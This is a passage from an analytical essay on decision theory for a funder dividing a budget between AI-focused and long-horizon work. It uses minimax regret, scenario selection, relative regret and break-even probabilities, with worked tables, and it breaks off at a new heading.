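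*Futures of Intelligence* also shows how much the forecast date depends on the definition. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. That 69-year gap is wider than the forty years between the worked table's two columns.

### Splitting the late date and the early date

The 2070 column may lump together very different futures. Suppose the funder replaces it with two columns, for 2050 and 2090. The illustrative payoffs below keep the old averages of 10 units for AI-focused work and 60 for long-horizon work.

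| Payoff | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2050 | Arrival in 2090 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work | 120 | 18 | 2 | 96 |
| Long-horizon work | 30 | 22 | 98 | 90 |

The largest regret of AI-focused work rises from 50 to 96, because it falls 96 units short of long-horizon work if AI arrives in 2090. The largest regret of long-horizon work is still 90, so the minimax-regret choice is now long-horizon work. If the funder can split the money, AI-focused work gets 90/(90 + 96), or about 48 per cent, down from 64 per cent. No board member has changed their estimate of how much good either cause does, on average, if AI arrives late.

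Replacing the 22 with any figure from 0 to 114 gives the same choice if all the money goes to one cause, and the same split if it is divided. The 22 looks low beside the 30 units that long-horizon work achieves after a 2030 arrival, and a funder who estimated each date separately might well choose a higher number.

A board member who favours AI-focused work can make the same objection about 2030. Recipients who can use 60 per cent of the money well by 2030 might use only 40 per cent well by 2028, but 80 per cent by 2032. Under the earlier assumption that $100 million would do 200 units of good if recipients could use all of it, AI-focused work yields 80 or 160 units. If long-horizon work yields 20 or 40, the averages are again unchanged, at 120 and 30.

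| Regret | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 | 2090 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused work | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 96 |
| Long-horizon work | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

AI-focused work is again the recommended choice, and its share of a split budget is 120/(120 + 96), or about 56 per cent. If the funder had split only the early column, the share would have been 71 per cent. A board can therefore move the share from 48 to 71 per cent by choosing which column to split. As with the list of options, someone who knows the payoffs can see which change would help the option they prefer.

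### Adding a century without transformative AI

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive by 2100, and Ord gives about 10 per cent to dates more than a century away. A funder could reasonably want a column for AGI arriving after 2100 or not at all.

Suppose AI-focused work then yields nothing, because there is no arrival for it to influence, and long-horizon work yields 110 units. Adding this column to the original table raises the largest regret of AI-focused work to 110. Long-horizon work becomes the best choice if all the money goes to one option, and if the money is split, the AI share falls to 90/(90 + 110), or 45 per cent. Zero is a little too low, since some safety research would also improve less powerful AI, but using 10 units instead would increase the AI share only to 47 per cent.

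Minimax regret does not use probabilities, so the new column either gets the same weight as the other two or is left out entirely. If a funder includes it, it gets that weight even if the funder gives it only a 2 per cent chance. If the funder leaves it out as too unlikely, the recommendation returns to 64 per cent.

The next table collects these results. Its last column uses the earlier square-root model of diminishing returns.

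| Dates in the table | Best undivided choice | AI share, proportional returns | AI share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2070 | AI-focused work | 64% | 56% |
| 2030, 2050, 2090 | Long-horizon work | 48% | 43% |
| 2028, 2032, 2050, 2090 | AI-focused work | 56% | 48% |
| 2030, 2070, none by 2100 | Long-horizon work | 45% | 40% |

Diminishing returns lower every share but do not change the pattern. In both models the funder gives each cause at least 40 per cent of the money in most rows, and never less than 36 per cent. If all the money must go to one cause, the choice of cause changes with every row.

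### What merging dates hides

In both examples, splitting a column raised somebody's largest regret. It can never lower one. To see why, go in the other direction and merge dates 1 and 2 into a single column m by averaging their payoffs, with weight w on date 1 and 1 − w on date 2:

V(a, m) = w·V(a, 1) + (1 − w)·V(a, 2)

The regret of option a in the merged column is the best merged payoff minus V(a, m). One single option has to supply that best merged payoff. With separate columns, the standard for date 1 can come from one option and the standard for date 2 from another, so the weighted average of the two standards is at least as high as the merged standard. Therefore:

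R(a, m) ≤ w·R(a, 1) + (1 − w)·R(a, 2) ≤ the larger of R(a, 1) and R(a, 2)

The second step holds because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. The other columns don't change, so merging can lower an option's largest regret but can't raise it. The argument applies to splits of the budget as well as to single causes.

In the late column of the worked table, long-horizon work is the best option in both 2050 and 2090, so the first inequality is an equality. The merged regret of AI-focused work is the average of 4 and 96, which is 50. Merging hides more when the best option differs between the dates. Under the earlier assumption that long-horizon work matures in 2046 and then yields 2.5 units a year, it would produce 10 units by 2050 and 110 by 2090, which also average 60. But AI-focused work, with 18 units, would be the better choice for a 2050 arrival. The merged column would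 show no regret for long-horizon work, although it would fall 8 units short of AI-focused work in 2050.

A coarse table therefore makes every option look safer than a detailed one does. It doesn't consistently favour one cause, because the effect depends on which option's bad arrival dates are averaged with better ones.

Merging also requires weights, which are probabilities. Equal weights on 2050 and 2090 treat the two as equally likely if arrival is late. With three-quarters of the weight on 2050, AI-focused work has a merged regret of 27 and gets 77 per cent of the money. With three-quarters on 2090, its merged regret is 73 and it gets 55 per cent. Unless the payoffs describe only 2070, a funder who uses one column for "late" has already assigned such weights, usually without noticing, even though many people choose minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities.

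Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise that makes such judgements explicit. A planner names a few *core* scenarios, attaches more extreme variants to each, and states only that a variant is no more likely than its core. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret across all the probabilities consistent with those statements. If 2050 is the core late date and 2090 its variant, the worst case for AI-focused work is that arrival is certainly late and the two dates are equally likely. Its expected regret is then 50, and its share returns to 64 per cent. The worked table therefore gives the right split for a funder who accepts that 2090 is no more likely than 2050, even if they will not say how likely 2030 is.

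Duplicate columns, in contrast, don't change the recommendation under minimax regret. If the funder lists 2070 twice with the same payoffs, every regret in the second column already appears in the first, so no row's maximum changes. The funder can therefore add as many similar dates as it likes without giving them extra influence. Duplicates do matter if the funder treats each column as equally likely and adds up the payoffs in each row. The original table gives totals of 130 for AI-focused work and 90 for long-horizon work, but counting 2070 twice makes them 140 and 150, which switches the choice to long-horizon work.

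### Why two dates determine a two-cause split

Adding a column that blends existing ones also leaves the recommendation unchanged, by the same argument as for merging. For example, adding an arrival in 2045 with payoffs halfway between the 2030 and 2070 figures (65 for AI-focused work and 45 for long-horizon work) would leave the split at 64 per cent. Omitting the years between two dates matters only if payoffs in those years are more extreme than a mixture of the payoffs at the two dates.

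Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner chooses n continuous quantities, some set of at most n + 1 scenarios, such as arrival dates, gives the same minimax regret plan as the full list, however long the list is. The result assumes that any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, that there is a single best plan, and that for each scenario the plans with regret below any given level form one connected region without dents.

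A two-cause split has one quantity to choose, the share f, so at most two dates are needed to determine the recommendation. In the four-date table, the regrets for 2032 and 2090 are both about 53 units at 56 per cent. Giving more to AI-focused work would raise the 2090 regret and giving less would raise the 2032 regret, so either change would increase the largest regret. The regrets for 2028 and 2050 at this split are only about 27 and 2, so the funder could delete both columns, or revise their payoffs considerably, without changing the recommendation.

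When a funder has more quantities to choose, the split can change in more directions, and it may take more arrival dates to rule out all of those changes. A funder dividing money among AI-focused work, long-horizon work and a patient fund chooses only two shares freely, since the third is whatever is left. Up to three dates may then determine the recommended split.

Zachary (2016) had already proved the one-quantity case in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, including for straight-line regrets like the funder's when returns are proportional to spending. The paper's main example is Britain's electricity supply plan for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid, the system operator, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. Too little would risk power cuts, whose cost it put at £17,000 per megawatt-hour not supplied, while each extra megawatt of capacity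 would cost £49,000.

National Grid considered 19 scenarios, five major ones and 14 minor variants. The minimax regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts, and Zachary showed that two of the minor variants determined it, one with low demand and slow change in the energy system and one with a cold winter. National Grid left a major scenario supplied by a government department out of its final analysis to keep its advice independent, and this made no difference. The major scenarios could have been considerably different without affecting the recommendation.

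Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability and minimising expected cost leads to practically the same result, 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary attributes this partly to the scenarios being fairly evenly spaced between the extremes. Anderson and Zachary report that a government-appointed panel of technical experts was still worried in 2021 about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were. The funder's dates are a harder case, because forecasters disagree about whether the far end of the range belongs in the table.

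The limit of n + 1 doesn't hold for projects that a funder must accept or reject whole. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three such projects and five scenarios. Minimax regret recommends funding nothing when all five scenarios are included, but removing any one changes the recommendation to funding at least one project, and in some cases all three. A foundation choosing among large indivisible grants therefore can't assume that a few arrival dates determine the recommendation. The problem doesn't arise with only two undivided causes, since each has one worst date.

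### How much scenario choice matters in other fields

Water-system planners have studied this question more than anyone who funds AI work. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) measures how much the choice of scenarios changes the scores and ranking of different plans. It uses a standard hypothetical problem in which a town releases phosphorus into a lake. Cutting pollution costs money, but the lake deteriorates sharply if pollution passes a threshold whose exact level is unknown.

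The researchers built 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each. Some sets covered the range of possible conditions evenly, others clustered around four contrasting futures, and the rest ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. The researchers tested 4,611 pollution plans against these sets and scored them with eleven measures of robustness, including minimax regret. They compared the rankings from two sets using a statistic that is 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when they are opposite.

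The scores often differed by more than 10 per cent between types of set, but the rankings mostly stayed similar. The number of scenarios had little effect. The main exceptions were measures based on the shape of the distribution of outcomes, such as its skew. McPhail and colleagues conclude that planners in this case would reach similar decisions whichever type of set they used, though they warn that the specific results probably don't generalise.

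This offers a funder only limited reassurance. The smallest sets in the experiment had 20 scenarios spread over five uncertain quantities, so even a clustered set covered a wide variety of conditions, whereas the worked table has only two scenarios. The ranking statistic also averages over thousands of plans, many of them similar, so it can stay high even when the top-ranked plan changes. The funder is ranking only two causes, which are very different, so any change in their order reverses the whole ranking.

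Other cases look more like the funder's. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* searched for the best reservoir management designs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, and found important differences between the designs that suited different groups of climate scenarios. A funder choosing a split is also searching for a design. In the Rufiji study, the scenarios influenced which designs the search produced, whereas the lake experiment ranked a fixed list of plans.

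Covering every plausible case evenly still requires judgement. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that analyses which assign no likelihoods still rest on assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors are independent. For arrival dates, the range matters most, because the two dates that decide the recommendation are often near its ends.

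### Choosing the dates and finding the two that bind

The funder can reduce the room for manipulation by settling the dates in a fixed order.

1. **Write down the event.** The board should agree on a definition of arrival before it looks at any forecasts, and then use only forecasts of something close to it. Mixing Patel's 2030 with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 would partly measure the difference between two definitions.

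2. **Set a cut-off for unlikely dates.** One possible rule is to ignore the earliest and latest tenths of a forecast. On Ord's forecast, that leaves everything from 2029 to about 2126, so a column for "none by 2100" belongs in the table. This step uses probabilities, but only to decide what counts as possible, and the board has to make that decision somehow. It should do so before anyone estimates payoffs.

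3. **Fill the range generously.** Extra columns can't distort the result by their number, so there is little reason to economise. It makes sense to put them closer together where the payoffs change fastest, which for AI-focused work is the next ten years. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by American presidential term, giving 28 per cent to the current term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to later ones. Terms would be sensible columns for a funder whose AI policy grants depend on who is in office.

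4. **Find the largest lead on each side.** For each date, subtract the smaller payoff from the larger. With proportional returns, the date on which AI-focused work has its largest lead and the date on which long-horizon work has its largest lead are the two that bind. The AI share is the first lead divided by the sum of both.

The table below does this for all the dates used so far.

| Arrival date | AI-focused work | Long-horizon work | Lead |
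|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 80 | 20 | AI-focused work by 60 |
| 2030 | 120 | 30 | AI-focused work by 90 |
| 2032 | 160 | 40 | AI-focused work by 120 |
| 2050 | 18 | 22 | Long-horizon work by 4 |
| 2070 | 10 | 60 | Long-horizon work by 50 |
| 2090 | 2 | 98 | Long-horizon work by 96 |
| None by 2100 | 0 | 110 | Long-horizon work by 110 |

Only two columns, 2032 and "none by 2100", determine the recommended split. They give AI-focused work 120/230 of the budget, or 52 per cent. If the whole budget had to go to one cause, AI-focused work would also be narrowly better, with a largest regret of 110 against 120. Neither of the worked table's original dates affects the split. The earliest date, 2028, doesn't affect it either, because recipients would have so little time to use the money before then. With square-root returns, the funder has to compare the regrets at each possible split, but again only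 two dates determine the result.

5. **Test the two binding dates.** The funder should remove each in turn and recalculate. Without "none by 2100", the next largest lead for long-horizon work is the 96 units in 2090, and the AI share rises to 56 per cent. Without 2032, the share falls to 45 per cent. Removing any other single column changes nothing. Research time should therefore go to the four payoffs in the binding columns, and to whether those dates deserve a place at all.

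6. **Look for a more extreme date nearby.** The table has nothing between 2032 and 2050, and AI-focused work might have its largest lead there. Suppose recipients could use all the money well by 2036 and nine-tenths of the research was still relevant, for a payoff of 180 units. If long-horizon work yielded 40, the lead would be 140 units, 2036 would replace 2032 as a binding date, and the AI share would be 56 per cent.

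7. **Repeat the exercise on a schedule.** Forecasts can move quickly in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. A fixed annual review lets the board respond to such changes without reopening the table whenever a new forecast suits one side. At each review it should ask first whether any date has crossed the cut-off, since a change in probability alone doesn't affect the split.

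## Counting regret as lost welfare or as lost resources

The regrets of 90 and 50 in the worked table measure *lost welfare*, meaning good left undone. A funder could instead count *lost resources*, meaning money that did less than it could have. Trustees may find dollars easier to discuss than arbitrary units of welfare, and they have to account for dollars anyway. But there are several ways to express a mistake in dollars, and some reverse the recommendation.

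### The worked table in dollars

The simplest method counts *misdirected money*, the dollars that went to the worse cause. A funder with $100 million misdirects all of it by giving only to AI-focused work if transformative AI arrives in 2070, or only to long-horizon work if it arrives in 2030. These two options tie, and an even split is best because it misdirects only $50 million in either case.

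That count leaves out how much worse the chosen cause was than the best one. *Wasted money* is the amount that could have been saved by doing the same good through the best cause. If AI arrives in 2070, $100 million of AI-focused work does 10 units of good. Long-horizon work does 60 units per $100 million, so it could have done those 10 units for $16.7 million, saving $83.3 million. If AI arrives in 2030, $100 million of long-horizon work does 30 units, which AI-focused work could have done for $25 million, saving $75 million. By this measure, long-horizon work has the smaller maximum loss.

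A funder could also measure regret as the *top-up* the chosen cause would need to match the best result. AI-focused work would need $600 million to do 60 units of good in the 2070 scenario, a top-up of $500 million. Long-horizon work would need $400 million to do 120 units in the 2030 scenario, a top-up of $300 million. Long-horizon work is again the better choice because it needs the smaller top-up.

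| Measure of loss | AI-focused work, arrival in 2070 | Long-horizon work, arrival in 2030 | Best undivided choice | AI share of a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost welfare | 50 units | 90 units | AI-focused work | 64% |
| Misdirected money | $100 million | $100 million | Tie | 50% |
| Wasted money | $83.3 million | $75 million | Long-horizon work | 47% |
| Top-up | $500 million | $300 million | Long-horizon work | 47% |

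A funder that gives a share f of its money to AI-focused work wastes $75(1 − f) million if AI arrives in 2030 and $83.3f million if it arrives in 2070. The two amounts are equal, at about $39 million, when f is 75/158.3, or about 47 per cent.

The same formula doesn't work for top-ups, because a top-up doesn't shrink in proportion to the share of money in the worse cause. Putting 300 and 500 into it gives 37.5 per cent, but at that split the funder would need a top-up of $88 million in the 2030 scenario and only $45 million in the 2070 one. The two top-ups are equal at 47 per cent, where each is about $65 million.

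### Why wasted money and top-ups agree

Let r be the good a choice achieves in a scenario divided by the best payoff available there. For a budget of $100 million with proportional returns:

Wasted money = 100(1 − r) million dollars

Top-up = 100(1/r − 1) million dollars

The waste and the top-up both depend only on r, and both fall as r rises. The option whose lowest r is highest therefore has both the smallest worst-case waste and the smallest worst-case top-up. The lowest r is one-sixth for AI-focused work, in the 2070 scenario, and one-quarter for long-horizon work, in the 2030 scenario, so long-horizon work does better on both measures.

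The quantity 1 − r is the *relative regret*, the share of the possible good that the funder failed to do. With the 47 per cent split, relative regret is about 39 per cent at both dates. The earlier calculation with good valued on a logarithmic scale gave the same split, because logarithms turn equal proportions into equal differences.

If both causes have square-root returns, the recommended share for AI-focused work is 46 per cent under relative regret, compared with 56 per cent under lost welfare. With the 46 per cent share, the funder achieves about 84 per cent of the best possible payoff for either arrival date.

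Waste and top-ups can rank the two causes differently if returns diminish in only one. Suppose that only AI-focused work has square-root returns and the funder must choose one cause. Long-horizon work then wastes $93.8 million in the 2030 scenario, because the first few AI grants could have done its 30 units of good for $6.2 million. AI-focused work still wastes $83.3 million in the 2070 scenario, so it becomes the better choice when regret is measured by waste. But it would need a top-up of $3.5 billion to do 60 units of good in that scenario, because each further grant does less. Long-horizon work still needs a top-up of only $300 million in the 2030 scenario, so it is the better choice when regret is measured by top-ups. A funder who expects one field to run out of good projects much sooner than the other has to decide which measure to use.

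### Multiplying the stakes

Suppose a trustee thinks the whole future depends on how transformative AI arrives, and that today's grants can affect this only if it arrives soon. That trustee might multiply every payoff in the 2030 column by ten. The payoffs become 1,200 and 300, the regret of long-horizon work rises from 90 to 900, and the AI share under lost welfare rises from 64 per cent to 900/950, or about 95 per cent.

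Relative regret doesn't change, because long-horizon work still does a quarter as much good as AI-focused work in that column and so still wastes $75 million. If someone multiplies the 2030 payoffs by k, the AI share under lost welfare is 90k/(90k + 50).

| 2030 payoffs multiplied by | AI share, lost welfare | AI share, relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 64% | 47% |
| 2 | 78% | 47% |
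| 10 | 95% | 47% |
| 100 | 99% | 47% |

A factor of ten is well beyond the published estimates of the future's value by date, but no evidence rules it out. The board can't settle the argument by giving each view its own column either. If the table has one 2030 column with the original payoffs and another with payoffs ten times as large, minimax regret depends only on the larger of the two 2030 regrets, and the AI share is again 95 per cent. So if the board counts regret as lost welfare, the trustee with the most extreme view of the stakes decides the split.

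Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, shows the same tendency in a pricing problem. A seller has one item and one possible buyer, who values it at somewhere between $1 and some upper limit. With a limit of $100, the seller could follow any of three rules:

- Maximin sets the price at $1, which guarantees a sale but may fall $99 short of what the buyer would have paid.
- Minimax regret picks a price at random between about $37 and $100. The expected shortfall is never more than $37, but a buyer who would pay only $30 never gets the item and the seller earns nothing.
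- The ratio rule picks at random from the whole range, with an 18 per cent chance of charging exactly $1. The seller can expect 18 per cent of the buyer's value whatever it is, though with a $100 buyer that means an expected shortfall of $82.

Minimax regret protects the seller where there is most to lose, but does less well on small sales. Hartline prefers ratios when a rule must work at every scale, and compares them to a percentage commission, which people also judge relative to the sale. On that view, choosing the 47 per cent split is like paying a 39 per cent fee for not knowing the arrival date. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) also defends the ratio as a scale-free benchmark when the unknown facts affect how much is at stake, but only for the purchasing problem it studies.

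Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, makes a similar case for choices that involve several criteria of unknown importance. Weber thinks a robust choice should stay the same if all the scores on one criterion are multiplied by ten. In one example, minimax regret chooses an option with scores of 1, 2 and 60 over one with scores of 12, 6 and 36. The best available scores are 24, 22 and 60, so the chosen option has a maximum regret of 23 and the other has 24. The chosen option achieves only 4 per cent of the best available score on the first criterion. When Weber reweights the criteria, its maximum regret goes from the smallest of the five options to the largest. The ratio rule chooses the more balanced option under either weighting.

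Weber also proves that an option's lowest ratio under any set of weights equals its lowest ratio on a single criterion, which is useful to a divided board. The proof carries over to the funder if arrival dates replace criteria and each date's weight combines its probability and its stakes. The 47 per cent split achieves 61 per cent of the best payoff at each date, so it achieves at least 61 per cent of the best plan's expected good, whatever probabilities and multipliers a trustee believes in. The 64 per cent split guarantees only 46 per cent.

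### What the ratio assumes

A funder who uses relative regret is in effect assuming that the best achievable result matters equally at every date, because relative regret divides each regret by the best payoff in its column. In the table of multipliers, counting the 2030 payoffs for half has the same effect. It reduces the best payoff in that column from 120 to 60, the same as in the 2070 column, and both measures then give a recommendation of 47 per cent.

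That assumption can be absurd. Suppose today's money would make almost no difference if AI arrived in 2070, with AI-focused work yielding 0.1 units and long-horizon work 0.6. A funder using relative regret would still give $53 million to long-horizon work, giving up 47 units in the 2030 scenario to avoid losing at most half a unit in the 2070 one. Using lost welfare, the funder would give 99 per cent to AI-focused work, which is plainly better.

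Relative regret also limits how much money a strong argument for one cause can move. Suppose the trustee multiplies only the 2030 payoff of AI-focused work by ten, because long-horizon work doesn't influence how AI arrives. The 2030 payoffs are then 1,200 for AI-focused work and 30 for long-horizon work. Lost welfare gives AI-focused work 96 per cent of the budget, while relative regret gives it 54 per cent. Under relative regret, even an infinite payoff would raise that share only to 55 per cent, because long-horizon work can't waste more than the whole $100 million. Some trustees will welcome this limit as protection against inflated claims, but others will reasonably object that if the claim is true, the board is ignoring most of what matters.

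The strongest reason to count welfare is that money matters only for what it can do. If the funder had known that AI would arrive in 2030, the wasted $75 million could have gone to AI-focused work and done 90 units of good. The $83.3 million wasted in the 2070 scenario could have done 50 units of good through long-horizon work. These losses of 90 and 50 units are the original regrets. Wasted dollars can replace lost welfare as the measure of regret only if a saved dollar is worth the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2070. That might be true of a foundation that would spend any savings on something like shrimp stunners, which do about the same good by 2030 whenever AI arrives, but it is not true of one that would put the savings into its best cause.

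### Deciding what counts as zero

A ratio also depends on what counts as zero good. Suppose someone adds 100 units to both 2030 payoffs because an early arrival would bring benefits unrelated to the grants. The payoffs become 220 and 130, and long-horizon work seems to achieve 59 per cent of the best result instead of 25 per cent. The AI share under relative regret falls from 47 to 33 per cent, although lost welfare is still 90 units.

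Economists often raise this objection to ratios. Hartline answers that many problems have a natural zero, the status quo, such as no sale or no trade. For the funder, the natural zero is leaving the money unspent, and a funder who uses ratios must measure every payoff from that zero.

A natural zero can also cause problems. If transformative AI never arrives and AI-focused work achieves nothing, no top-up would be large enough to match the best result. *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information* (2019) similarly uses ordinary regret because the ratio in its problem is always unbounded. Measuring regret as wasted money avoids this problem because the waste can't exceed the budget.

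Wilson (2025), in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, explains that moving the zero point can change relative regret but not ordinary regret, while changing the units can change ordinary regret but not relative regret. Wilson studies variants that neither change affects, including one that divides each regret by the gap between the best and worst options.

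With only two causes, applying that variant to each date gives the same result as counting misdirected money. The worse cause falls short by the whole gap between the best and worst payoffs, so funding either cause alone has a maximum regret of 100 per cent, and the best split is even. But adding a poor option can change the result. If the board adds "leave the money unspent" to the list, the worst payoff at each date becomes zero and the gap equals the best payoff. The variant is then the same as relative regret, which gives the 47 per cent split. A board that picks this variant to avoid arguing about where to set zero may therefore still have to decide whether doing nothing belongs on the list.

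### How the unit affects the choice of dates and options

When the funder counts regret as wasted money rather than lost welfare, the recommendation depends much less on the choice of arrival dates. The next table shows regret in both units for the sets of dates used earlier, assuming proportional returns.

| Dates in the table | Undivided choice, lost welfare | AI share, lost welfare | Undivided choice, wasted money | AI share, wasted money |
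|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2070 | AI-focused work | 64% | Long-horizon work | 47% |
| 2030, 2050, 2090 | Long-horizon work | 48% | Long-horizon work | 43% |
| 2028, 2032, 2050, 2090 | AI-focused work | 56% | Long-horizon work | 43% |
| 2030, 2070, none by 2100 | Long-horizon work | 45% | Long-horizon work | 43% |

Long-horizon work does a quarter as much good as AI-focused work if transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2032, so it wastes $75 million whichever of those dates the table uses. For late arrival dates, the waste from AI-focused work can rise only from $83 million to $100 million, while its lost welfare rises from 50 to 110 units. The waste varies so little partly because the illustrative numbers keep the early payoffs in the same proportion, but the $100 million ceiling does not depend on those numbers.

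Regret measured as wasted money still depends on the list of options, because the best payoff at each date comes from that list. Adding the patient fund leaves long-horizon work as the best undivided choice under this measure. But adding an emergency programme that yields 200 units in 2030 and nothing in 2070 would raise the waste from long-horizon work to $85 million, making AI-focused work the best undivided choice at $83.3 million. If the funder can split the money among AI-focused work, long-horizon work and the patient fund, AI-focused work gets 48 per cent and the fund gets the rest, which is close to the even split under lost welfare.

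### Why measures of robustness disagree

Water planners have compared many ways of scoring a plan across uncertain futures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, break each measure into three steps. The planner first decides whether to use raw results, regrets or a pass-or-fail test, then chooses which scenarios to count, such as only the worst or all of them. Finally, the planner combines the remaining numbers into one score, for instance by averaging them or measuring their spread.

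The researchers applied ten measures to three cases. In southern Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for desalination plants, rainwater tanks and other new water supplies under 125 scenarios. At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 rules for releasing water under 28 climate scenarios. Keeping the lake high helps farmers in summer but increases the risk of floods. For the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood protection plans under 3,000 scenarios.

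For each pair of measures, the researchers calculated how often the two measures ranked two plans in the same order. The table shows how often minimax regret agreed with four of the other measures.

| Minimax regret compared with | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result (maximin) | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
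| Average result | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| 90th-percentile regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Shortfalls from a plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

The last step, combining the numbers, had the most influence. Measures that used averages or a single value mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with measures of the distribution's shape.

The comparison with maximin is closest to the funder's problem. Maximin and minimax regret both use the value from the worst scenario without further calculation, so they differ only in the first step, as do lost welfare and relative regret. Changing that step made little difference in four of the five columns but a large difference in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans failed to meet demand in any year of their worst scenario, so they all scored zero under maximin and couldn't be ranked against each other.

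The Lake Como irrigation result shows how much the standard of comparison can matter. The measure in the table's last row adds up a plan's shortfalls from its own median result rather than from the best plan. It ordered only 6 per cent of pairs of plans the same way as minimax regret, so the two rankings were almost opposite.

None of the ten measures divides regret by the best result, so the study doesn't show how often lost welfare and relative regret would rank plans differently in practice. McPhail and colleagues point out that if one plan is better than another in every scenario, the choice of measure doesn't affect their order. In the worked table, AI-focused work is better at one date and long-horizon work at the other, so the two measures can rank them differently.

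The study's advice on choosing a measure also helps in choosing a unit. A city that must meet its demand for water may worry about building expensive plants it turns out not to need, which regret measured in money captures. An agency with a fixed budget for restoring streams may care only about the ecological benefit, so it should measure that benefit directly. The funder with $100 million is more like the agency, because its budget is fixed and only the amount of good it does can vary.

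### Which unit to use

Lost welfare should be the default for a funder with a fixed budget who wants to do as much good as possible. The board then has to decide how much a unit of good in the 2030 column counts relative to one in the 2070 column, but it needn't agree on a single number. If every trustee accepts a multiplier between 0.5 and 2, the AI share lies between 47 and 78 per cent, and the board can limit its debate to that range.

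Relative regret is a reasonable fallback when trustees' multipliers differ by factors of ten or more, because using it prevents any trustee from moving the split by scaling up a whole column. Before using it, the board should remove any date at which the money could do very little good under every option. Otherwise that date gets as much influence as one at which a great deal is at stake.

Measuring regret in top-ups suits a funder who has a fixed goal and can ask for more money. For example, a government that had promised a certain level of protection would want to know how much a wrong guess about the date could raise the cost. Measuring it in wasted money suits a funder whose savings would go to a programme that is worth the same at every date.

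Unlike the other measures, misdirected money has the practical advantage of requiring no payoffs. The board only has to know which cause is better for each arrival date. A small donor might be confident that AI-focused work is better if AI arrives early and long-horizon work is better if it arrives late, but have no idea by how much. That donor can still use misdirected money to justify an even split.

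Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared policies for Europe's energy transition under five measures of robustness and advised analysts to use more than one. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) offers a way to combine such measures when setting a price. It scores each pricing rule on its worst revenue, largest regret and worst ratio, each as a fraction of the best attainable on that measure, and chooses the rule whose lowest score is highest. In the worked table, this method gives AI-focused work about 50 per cent of the budget, a split that scores at least 71 per cent on all three measures. A funder who cares only about lost welfare and relative regret can leave out the worst payoff, which raises the AI share to 58 per cent and gives a score of 85 per cent on both remaining measures.

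## Whether to use minimax regret or probabilities

A funder who is willing to say how likely each arrival date is doesn't need a regret table. They can multiply each payoff by the probability of its date, add up each row and choose the option with the highest total. If p is the probability of the 2030 scenario and 1 − p the probability of the 2070 one, the expected payoffs in the worked table are:

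AI-focused work: 120p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 110p

Long-horizon work: 30p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 30p

The two expected payoffs are equal when 140p = 50, so the *break-even probability* is 50/140, or about 36 per cent. AI-focused work has a higher expected payoff than long-horizon work only if the chance of the 2030 scenario is above that.

The funder therefore doesn't need a precise forecast, because someone who puts the chance at 40 per cent makes the same choice as someone who puts it at 95 per cent. A funder whose forecast is on the wrong side of the break-even loses 1.4 expected units for each percentage point between the true probability and 36 per cent. For example, a funder who believes 50 per cent when the evidence supports 30 loses 8 expected units by choosing AI-focused work. If the evidence supports only 10 per cent, the loss is 36 units.

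Current forecasts support different choices. If we count every arrival before 2040 as the early scenario, the expert panel's figure of roughly 20 per cent supports long-horizon work, while Ord's median of 2038 supports AI-focused work.

### Why minimax regret agrees with even odds

The break-even probability is also the most AI-focused work can fall short by, 50 units, divided by the sum of that and the 90 units for long-horizon work, which gives 36 per cent. It is below one half whenever AI-focused work has the smaller of the two regrets. Minimax regret therefore picks AI-focused work in exactly the cases where someone who gave each date an even chance would pick it.

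The same holds for any two options that are each best in one of two scenarios, because each option's only regret is the other's lead in the scenario where the other is best. A funder who uses minimax regret because they think any probability would be arbitrary therefore chooses as if they had named 50 per cent. This agreement depends on the table having exactly two columns. Listing 2070 twice, as in the earlier example, changes the even-odds choice but not the minimax regret choice.

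A split also implies a probability for the 2030 scenario. Under the square-root model of diminishing returns, minimax regret gives 56 per cent of the budget to AI-focused work. A funder maximising expected good would choose the same split if they put the chance of the 2030 scenario at about 40 per cent. With proportional returns, the 64 per cent split is best only at the break-even probability, where every split has the same expected payoff of about 49 units. Anderson and Zachary cite a general result that if the planner can mix plans and the cost or regret functions are convex, the minimax plan is also the best plan on average for some set of probabilities. A board that has chosen a split can therefore work out the probability it implies and ask whether any trustee believes it.

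### A choice that no probability supports

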